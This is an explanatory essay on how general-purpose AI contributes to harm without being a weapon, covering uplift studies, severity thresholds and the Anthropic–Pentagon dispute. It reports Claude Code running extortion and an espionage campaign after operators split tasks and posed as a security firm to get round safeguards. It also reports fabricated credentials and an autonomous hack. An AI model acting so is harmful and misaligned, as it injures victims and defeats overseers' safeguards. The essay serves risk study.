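# How AI systems that are not weapons can cause serious harm, and how developers assess the risk

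## What makes an AI system a weapon, and what counts as serious harm

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions. With access to tools such as a web browser, the same model can act as an agent, which means it takes a series of actions towards a goal. Companies sell these systems for office work, study and conversation, and very few customers intend to use them as weapons.

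AI systems that are not weapons can still contribute to serious harm. A user can get dangerous knowledge from a model or use it to manipulate other people. A chatbot can hurt the person who relies on it, an agent can go beyond its instructions, and widespread ordinary use can disrupt jobs, public information and institutions. The companies that build the most capable models try to assess some of these dangers before release, under rules they write and publish themselves. Any such assessment depends on when an AI system counts as a weapon and how much harm counts as serious, and people often leave both vague.

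### Design, integration and use

A weaponised AI system is one that someone has designed, adapted or used to deliberately injure people, or to destroy or disable what they depend on. Any other system is unweaponised, whatever it might be capable of. Because the definition depends on what people have done with a system, the same software can be a harmless office tool in one place and a weapon in another.

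Some AI systems are weapons by design. The clearest case is the fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive defines it in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) as a weapon that takes people out of the loop entirely and automates both selecting and engaging targets.

A general-purpose AI model can also become part of a weapon when it is integrated with other systems. For example, an engineer could take a model that drafts emails for one customer and, without changing the model itself, connect it to sensor feeds and a list of targets for another customer. The weapon is the whole system, and the model is one component of it, much as a commercial diesel engine can be a component of a tank.

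The remaining route is to use a civilian system as it is. Programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, every day to fix bugs. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used it to steal victims' data and hold it for ransom. The assistant chose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), includes the case.

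Whether an AI system is military is a separate question from whether it is a weapon. An army that uses a language model to forecast its need for spare parts has a military AI system but not an AI weapon. Conversely, civilian products can be used in war. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has declared that it unequivocally opposes the weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. The features that attract armed forces, such as autonomous navigation and the tracking of people and objects, come from drones for farming and photography.

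AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that were used in weapons of mass destruction but also had civilian purposes. Arms-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it covers any technology with a good main purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend. Nearly every general-purpose model is dual use in this broad sense, so the label alone is little help in identifying which models deserve worry.

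### Claude and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, concerns a single model with both weapon and non-weapon uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the basic facts, which neither party disputes. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

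This policy does not draw its line between weapons and other uses. Anthropic's terms left room for a cyber operation that shuts down an enemy's power grid, which would make Claude part of a weapon. Anthropic refused mass surveillance, which may gravely damage civil liberties but is hard to call an instrument for injuring or destroying. Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he rejected fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He said such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence, and he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

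In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about the uses themselves. Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar point when he met the company on 24 February, saying that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

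Two courts have since ruled in opposite directions under different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, and that Anthropic did not meet the defence procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority read that law as requiring no bad motive. It was enough that the department could reasonably fear a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also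 traced the designation to the contract term Anthropic had refused, and saw no connection with its public advocacy.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

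In the California case, the usage policy for the department is only a contractual limit. Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Whether that would make Claude part of a weapon depends on what it did there, since choosing targets would count and translating documents would not. A developer in Anthropic's position may be unable to find out which it was.

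### Misuse, accident and structure

Weapons involve somebody who wants to do harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that AI can cause harm without such a person, and their distinction between misuse, accident and structural risk has become a common way to classify AI risks.

Misuse is harm that someone intends. The extortion with Claude Code is an example, and Boulanin and colleagues give another from politics. In the last days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were supposed to keep silent in the media under campaign rules, a fake audio recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. He denied it, but the clip spread and he lost the election. Researchers still dispute whether the clip changed the result. It was misuse either way, but it counts as a weapon only if a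 fair election is one of the things that people depend on and an attacker can disable.

An accident is unintended harm from a system's intended use. Some accidents are failures, such as when a self-driving car crashes or a chatbot states something false. Others happen even though the technology does what its makers wanted. The success of the internal combustion engine led to emissions that now warm the planet. Recommendation software on social media was meant to show each person content they like. Boulanin and colleagues blame its success at this for echo chambers and political polarisation, though that claim is more contested than the one about engines.

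Structural risk is the risk of harm from the combined effect of many uses of AI on society. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents look at the end of the causal chain, where a particular system hurts somebody. If automation raises unemployment and unrest follows, they will not find a faulty system or a guilty user.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories correspond loosely to the older terms. Malicious use is close to misuse. "Malfunction" is narrower than "accident", because an engine that pollutes while running perfectly has not malfunctioned. Systemic risks correspond roughly to structural ones, but European law uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose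 models.

### A tree of accountability

These categories describe what kind of event a harm is, but they are less useful for identifying who could have prevented it. In *TASRA*, Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) therefore sort harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

Critch and Russell borrow their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers try to list every way a system can fail. The root of the tree is the event to avoid, here an AI technology causing harm on the scale of a society. Below the root, a series of yes-or-no questions divides the possibilities so that every case falls somewhere. Critch and Russell concede that covering every case doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover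 them all.

| Question | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| If so, do the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| If so, do they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| If so, do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | 4. Wilful indifference |
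| If so, are they primarily state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation |

Only the last two types involve a weapon. The other four need nobody who wishes anyone ill.

Shelfwise is an imaginary AI assistant that reads a pharmacy's sales figures and orders its medicines. Suppose that pharmacies with this kind of software all stock up on insulin in response to the same rumour of a shortage, and insulin runs out across a country for several weeks.

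Responsibility for a harm is diffuse when no one group is accountable for the technology that caused it. The insulin shortage would be an example if six rival firms sold such assistants, each sensible enough by itself, and the assistants' orders triggered one another and caused the run on insulin. The paper's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies sent US share prices tumbling within minutes.

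If a single firm makes Shelfwise, it matters how large an effect the firm expected. A small team might write the program for forty village pharmacies, release it free online, and find half the country's pharmacies using it a year later. Any harm it then causes could be far bigger than the team expected. Critch and Russell tell a similar story about a chatbot that advises young adults on stress and does well in a six-month trial. After release, whole circles of friends receive the same advice to get some distance from their stressors. They take it more seriously because their friends have heard it too, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. Nobody foresaw this because the trial had not recruited groups of friends.

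A more ambitious firm might aim at the national market from the start and expect its software to reduce the number of empty shelves. It trains the software to maximise the number of days on which a pharmacy has everything in stock, and the software learns that the best way to do this is to order heavily at the first rumour of a shortage. The harm is then worse than the firm expected. The same thing happens in the paper with an email assistant, whose makers measure how much people use it but never ask how they feel. The assistant learns from how often people send its suggested replies. They send more of them when its explanations make them nervous about the recipient, so over the years the assistant makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful.

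If an engineer at the firm predicts the insulin shortage in a memo, and the managers ignore it because heavy ordering also brings in larger fees, the case becomes one of wilful indifference. The managers don't want to harm diabetics, but they have decided to accept that harm.

Whether a state is involved matters only if someone wants patients to go without insulin. It is criminal weaponisation if a gang builds the software to corner the supply and extort money from hospitals, and state weaponisation if a government builds it to cut off a rebel province. Patients lack insulin in every version, and the program itself could be almost the same in the four versions without a weapon.

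The tree works less well for general-purpose products that a customer turns into weapons, because all its questions are about the creators. Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected", but they discuss a delivery-drone algorithm that someone repurposes to carry explosives under criminal weaponisation. The extortion with Claude Code also fits two categories, depending on who counts as the creator. If the criminals are the creators of the scheme, it is criminal weaponisation. If Anthropic is the creator, the tree classifies it as wilful indifference, because Anthropic is one company that expects a major impact, publicly warns of substantial risks and intends no harm. The company's safeguards don't change that result, because the tree has no separate branch for a developer who foresees a danger and works hard to reduce it.

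### How many deaths, how many dollars

Critch and Russell don't give a number for "societal scale". Developers of the most capable models need one because their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess severe risks and decide whether to release a model, must state which harms they cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

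If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds of billions" at least two hundred billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times higher than the governance document's for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage. OpenAI explains that it wrote the governance document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It says it set the higher threshold because the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and because its other safety work covers many lesser harms. An insulin shortage that killed sixty people in one incident would meet the governance document's threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's, unless many more patients were gravely injured.

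Fixed numerical thresholds let people who disagree about a model argue about the same question. But they suit explosions and epidemics better than small increases in risk spread across millions of people. If a product with 100 million users raised each user's chance of dying in a given year by one in 100,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times the legal figure. Yet no single incident would kill more than one person, and nobody could tell which deaths the product caused, because several hundred thousand people in a group that size die every year anyway. The Preparedness Framework's definition does not specify that the deaths must come from a single incident, so the toll would reach its threshold of thousands within a few years. The harm would still fit the framework poorly, because OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for harms that are immediate or have no feasible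 remedy.

Some widespread harms cause no deaths and little measurable financial loss. An assistant could, for example, leave fifty million people slightly more anxious, or slightly worse at telling true reports from false ones. Critch and Russell compare such effects to lead in food, which slowly damages mental health although the amount in any one meal is imperceptible. They would treat harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough, which covers these cases but gives a company no threshold to test against. The governance document could still cover some of them, because its figures are examples within a wider definition. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation among its risk categories, although interference in an election may kill nobody.

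### The kitchen knife

Someone may object to these distinctions on the grounds that software is a tool like any other, so the user alone is responsible for what comes of it. Many ordinary goods fit this view. A kitchen knife can kill, but nobody calls it a weapon when it is used for cooking, or prosecutes its maker when a buyer stabs someone. Boulanin and colleagues themselves note that Toyota's pick-up trucks became the vehicle of choice of the terrorist organisation ISIS, which did not make Toyota an arms manufacturer.

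The objection is right that a language model in an office is no more a weapon than a knife in a kitchen drawer. But the comparison fails in several ways on the question of who bears responsibility.

Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI has made large influence operations and cyberattacks possible for people without much money or skill, and that it lets each of them do far more. Someone with a knife, by contrast, has to be near the victim and can attack only so many people. The printing press and the internet also extended what individuals could do, so AI differs in degree, though the difference is large. Scale also makes developers' mistakes more serious, because a fault in a popular model appears in millions of conversations at once, while a knife maker's bad batch reaches a few shops. Even harmless advice can become dangerous when enough people receive it. Critch and Russell observe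 that a bot can safely send one person to Central Park for lunch, but a million copies giving the same advice would cause a dangerous crush.

Unlike a knife, an AI system can make choices. In the extortion case, the software picked the data and set the ransom. Undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California include that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that this risk grows when the models act with little or no supervision. The extortionist is still guilty of extortion, but the developer had far more influence than he did over how the software makes such choices.

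Some harms occur even though no user did anything wrong. The pharmacists who installed Shelfwise did nothing that a careful pharmacist would not do. If only users can be responsible, nobody is responsible for the missing insulin, and no one has much reason to prevent the next shortage. The law has long handled such cases through liability for defective goods and official testing of food and medicines. Those are duties of makers, so anyone who cites them to defend the knife comparison has given up the claim that the user alone is responsible.

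The comparison with a knife holds best where the developer has least control. Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on its commercial service as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. It can do neither in the department's systems, so an officer who used Claude there for a forbidden purpose would be much more like the man with the knife.

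## How access to knowledge and skills can help someone cause harm

Someone who wants to kill many people and asks a chatbot for help still has most of the work ahead. They need a workable plan, the right materials, and the skill to turn those materials into something dangerous, and they must release it before the police or their own mistakes stop them. Analysts describe these steps, starting with intent, as a chain because a failure at any one of them ends the attempt.

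A model makes a difference only if it helps someone with a step that would otherwise have stopped them. A flawless plan doesn't help someone who can't get the materials, and a trained chemist gains nothing from a beginner's chemistry lesson. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a determined amateur has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of then getting the materials, a 1% chance of doing the skilled work and a 50% chance of a successful release. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of 1 in 2,000. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would double the overall chance to 1 in 1,000, while one that raised the chance of doing the skilled work from 1% to 10% would increase it tenfold, to 1 in 200.

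People with violent aims use chatbots. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on the militant group Boko Haram, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda. In India, police investigated a doctor and several others who had allegedly asked chatbots about the poison ricin. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article that draws on The Guardian, it is unclear whether the answers contributed to the alleged plot. Judging whether a model helped such people requires knowing how far they would have got without it.

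### Uplift

Researchers call this difference uplift. It is the share of people who succeed with the model minus the share who succeed without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model

If 3 in 100 people can do a task with ordinary web searches, and 5 in 100 can do it when they also use a chatbot, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Many studies report a ratio instead, which here would be about 1.7. A ratio can mislead when the starting rate is tiny, because going from 3 in a million to 5 in a million also gives a ratio of about 1.7.

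Some researchers use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that it most commonly means any change in human performance caused by access to AI, whether the person is trying to cure a disease or spread one. The paper avoids using the word as a label for studies because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to estimate, or the direction of the effect.

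The danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does:

expected added harm = attempts × uplift × harm per success

Suppose that 50 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, that a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that each success kills 10,000 people. These figures are all invented. The expected added harm is 50 × 0.002 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. That would mean about one extra attack every ten years, so in most years nobody would notice anything. Researchers would also struggle to detect the change in an experiment, because they would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of noticing it. An experiment that finds no clear uplift is therefore only limited reassurance when a single success would be catastrophic.

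### The choice of baseline

The success rate "without the model" depends on what the person has instead, and developers disagree about that. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares the model's effect with a world without generative AI. These baselines are similar but can become less so, for example if laboratory equipment gets cheaper and easier to use. Google's baseline would include that improvement, while OpenAI's would still be limited to the tools of 2021.

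A third option is to compare the new model with models that people can already use. Reflection, a company that makes open models, did this before releasing its Beam model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or another open model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. Experts had drawn up 14 features that a workable plan should contain. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

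Suppose that 6% of novices could complete some dangerous task with a new model. The other rates in this example are invented too.

| What the novice has instead | Success rate without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2% | 4 points |
| Today's tools, but no generative AI | 3% | 3 points |
| A rival model that is already public | 5% | 1 point |

Comparing a model with a rival model is the best way to judge what releasing it would change, but this can hide a steady rise in risk. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the risk by one point, each can truthfully report a small uplift, although the risk has grown by ten points. A fixed baseline reveals the total, but using one can mean holding a company responsible for a danger that would exist without its model. Google tries to account for both comparisons by setting its thresholds against a world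 without generative AI, then considering what other public models offer when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether models help beginners with real laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

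The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

The models looked more helpful on smaller steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and had a higher success rate at almost every intermediate stage the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as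 likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

This trial can't rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The tasks were also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project.

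The result still surprised experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it beforehand. The median guess was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

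The forecasters also considered an imaginary repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The risk rose much less than fivefold, presumably because the estimate includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which have little to do with novices. The increase is still large in absolute terms. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so an extra 0.4 percentage points would mean an expected 400 deaths in that year if every such outbreak killed just 100,000 people.

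### What the trial leaves open about later models

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. In a post for the research organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author, calls the trial a mid-2025 snapshot and says it directly tested only one threat model, a novice who wants to do laboratory work. He also thinks it may understate what people could do outside the experiment, where they would have longer to learn how to use the models. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. The experiment cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, because companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

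No published randomised trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with models from 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The closest thing to an update is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the original records by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which starts with choosing components on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

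But the participants' notebooks showed that many had ordered the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with both the right components and the right method, so their success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their evidence is about the quality of the advice, though, and researchers would need new participants to find out how many more novices would succeed with it.

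The measured effect is much larger for tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 leaves little doubt that access helped. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better working alone, so the novices probably did not get the best results the models could give. The study had only 57 participants, and it tested knowledge that an attacker might need, which is far from the ability to carry out an attack.

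### Cyberattacks

The gap between reading instructions on a screen and carrying them out in a laboratory matters much less in hacking, because nearly all the skilled work happens on a computer. A model with the right tools can do that work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Claude also made things up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

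Unlike the biology studies, the campaign involved real attackers breaking into real organisations. But it had no comparison group, and the account comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A state-backed group could probably have broken into some of those targets without Claude, but Claude may have let a few people attack more targets at once.

If the formula for added harm treats the number of attempts as fixed, it leaves out the harm from additional attempts. For example, a gang working by hand might attack 10 companies a month and break into 10% of them. With an AI agent, it might attack 100 and break into 8%. The uplift per attempt is minus 2 percentage points, yet the gang now breaks into eight companies a month instead of one. Assessors therefore have to compare total expected harm with and without the model. OpenAI allows for this in its middle level of cyber risk, which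 covers models that help small organisations by removing the bottlenecks that keep them from attacking more widely.

Human operators may not always be necessary either. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The objection that the information is already public

Most of what a chatbot can tell a would-be attacker was in textbooks and scientific papers long before chatbots existed, so a sceptic can argue that refusing to repeat it achieves little. Measuring uplift is a fair way to test this argument, because uplift counts only what people can do with a model beyond what they can do with public information. If the sceptic is right, people with a model should do about as well as people with a search engine.

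A frightening answer from a chatbot is poor evidence of uplift if nobody has checked what a search engine would have provided. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND experiment with models from the summer of 2023, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon, then ran a larger study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, and experts graded them without knowing who had used a model. In all four fields, some of the model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools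 only for radiological weapons.

Zhang and colleagues' control group had the whole internet and plenty of time, and still did far worse, so the sceptic's argument fails for the problems they were set. Finding the right facts among thousands of pages, and seeing how they apply to one's own problem, is a large part of what an expert does. A model can tailor an answer to a person's equipment and knowledge. It can also look at a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong, whereas a paper describes only the version that worked. A model also speeds up the work, which matters to someone who might otherwise give up or get caught.

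How useful such help is depends on whether it is correct. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave wrong advice about DNA, and people who used them more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### The objection that hands-on skill is the real obstacle

Many biologists think the main barrier is laboratory work. Written instructions can't give anyone steady hands or the ability to notice when cells look unhealthy. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies the expertise of organisations that already have laboratories and researchers, but does not remove the need for it. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy of Stanford considers the net effect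 of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis.

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, that learning to follow a whole protocol correctly takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse don't require that last skill. They also point out that American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and medical science every year, and that school pupils learn basic laboratory skills.

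In the laboratory trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, only about one person in seventeen across both groups had completed all three core tasks. Basic skills seem easier to acquire than those who raise the objection assume, but most beginners still cannot do several hard tasks in a row.

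Robots may weaken the barrier further. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, reports that one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. Nobody needed manual dexterity for that step, but someone still had to own the robot and load it, and one step is only a small part of a whole project.

Even if the objection is right about novices, it doesn't cover people who already have the skill. In an invented example, a model that triples a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% gives an uplift of 0.2 percentage points. If it raises a trained scientist's chance from 10% to 14%, the ratio is only 1.4, but the uplift is 4 points, twenty times as much. Far fewer scientists than amateurs want to hurt anyone, so either group could account for more of the total added risk. Righetti expects trials with experts to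 be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Lentzos's point about amplified expertise is therefore reassuring about amateurs but somewhat alarming about well-equipped organisations.

### The same knowledge for defenders and scientists

Withholding dangerous knowledge can hinder useful work, since most people who ask about viruses want to study or treat disease. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The robot experiment in *ABC-Bench* could also be a step towards a new medicine. OpenAI has worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on ways to test how well a model can propose and improve laboratory experiments, in the hope of speeding up research.

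Defenders can use models to reduce several terms in the formula for added harm. A security team that finds and fixes its own weaknesses before attackers find them lowers an attacker's chance of success, and a faster vaccine lowers the number of deaths per attack. Google cites the potential for automated defence as one reason it does not call for even stronger protection against theft of models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. Defences against biological attacks are slower to deploy, because people have to make, test and distribute a vaccine, while a company can send out a software update within hours.

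Governments and companies are trying to get the benefits of AI without the danger. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also give vetted users access to more advanced capabilities, so that a vaccine researcher does not face the same refusals as an unvetted user.

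Vetting works best when bad intentions are visible, and in research they often aren't. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. One case, according to Digi24, involved planning experiments to help a bird-flu virus adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic was suspicious partly because some of the users had found ways round its restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests.

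## How a model can be used to manipulate people

A fraudster who can persuade people to send him their savings doesn't need their passwords, and a government that can persuade a rival country's voters to stay at home doesn't need to hack voting machines. Both need to hold convincing conversations with thousands of people. Language models can do this, and using them this way requires no laboratory skills.

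Someone who wants to manipulate people can give a model a hidden aim and let it talk to the targets directly, or have it draft messages to send under a false name. Chatbots can also flatter people and make them dependent when nobody is trying to influence them, but that is a different problem.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) divides it into rational persuasion and harmful manipulation. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, and it works only if the other person still accepts them after scrutiny. Harmful manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a type of manipulation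 that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate because it forcibly takes options away.

Suppose a retiree asks an investment firm's chatbot whether to move her savings into a risky fund. The chatbot persuades her rationally if it shows her the fund's record, including the bad years, and makes clear that the firm earns a fee. It manipulates her if it hints that a loving grandmother would already have signed. It deceives her if it falsely says that the fund has never lost money. The firm coerces her if it freezes her account until she agrees.

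Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to bypass a person's judgement. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. If the teacher ignores the remark about grandmothers, or buys the fund and does well, she has lost no money, but the attempt to manipulate her is still a process harm.

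Not everyone counts a manipulative process as a harm in itself. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Google DeepMind's own announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), also includes the outcome when it describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. Developers have a practical reason to examine the process too. They can count a model's manipulative remarks before release, but the outcome depends on who is listening and what they do next.

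### Nine experiments in three countries

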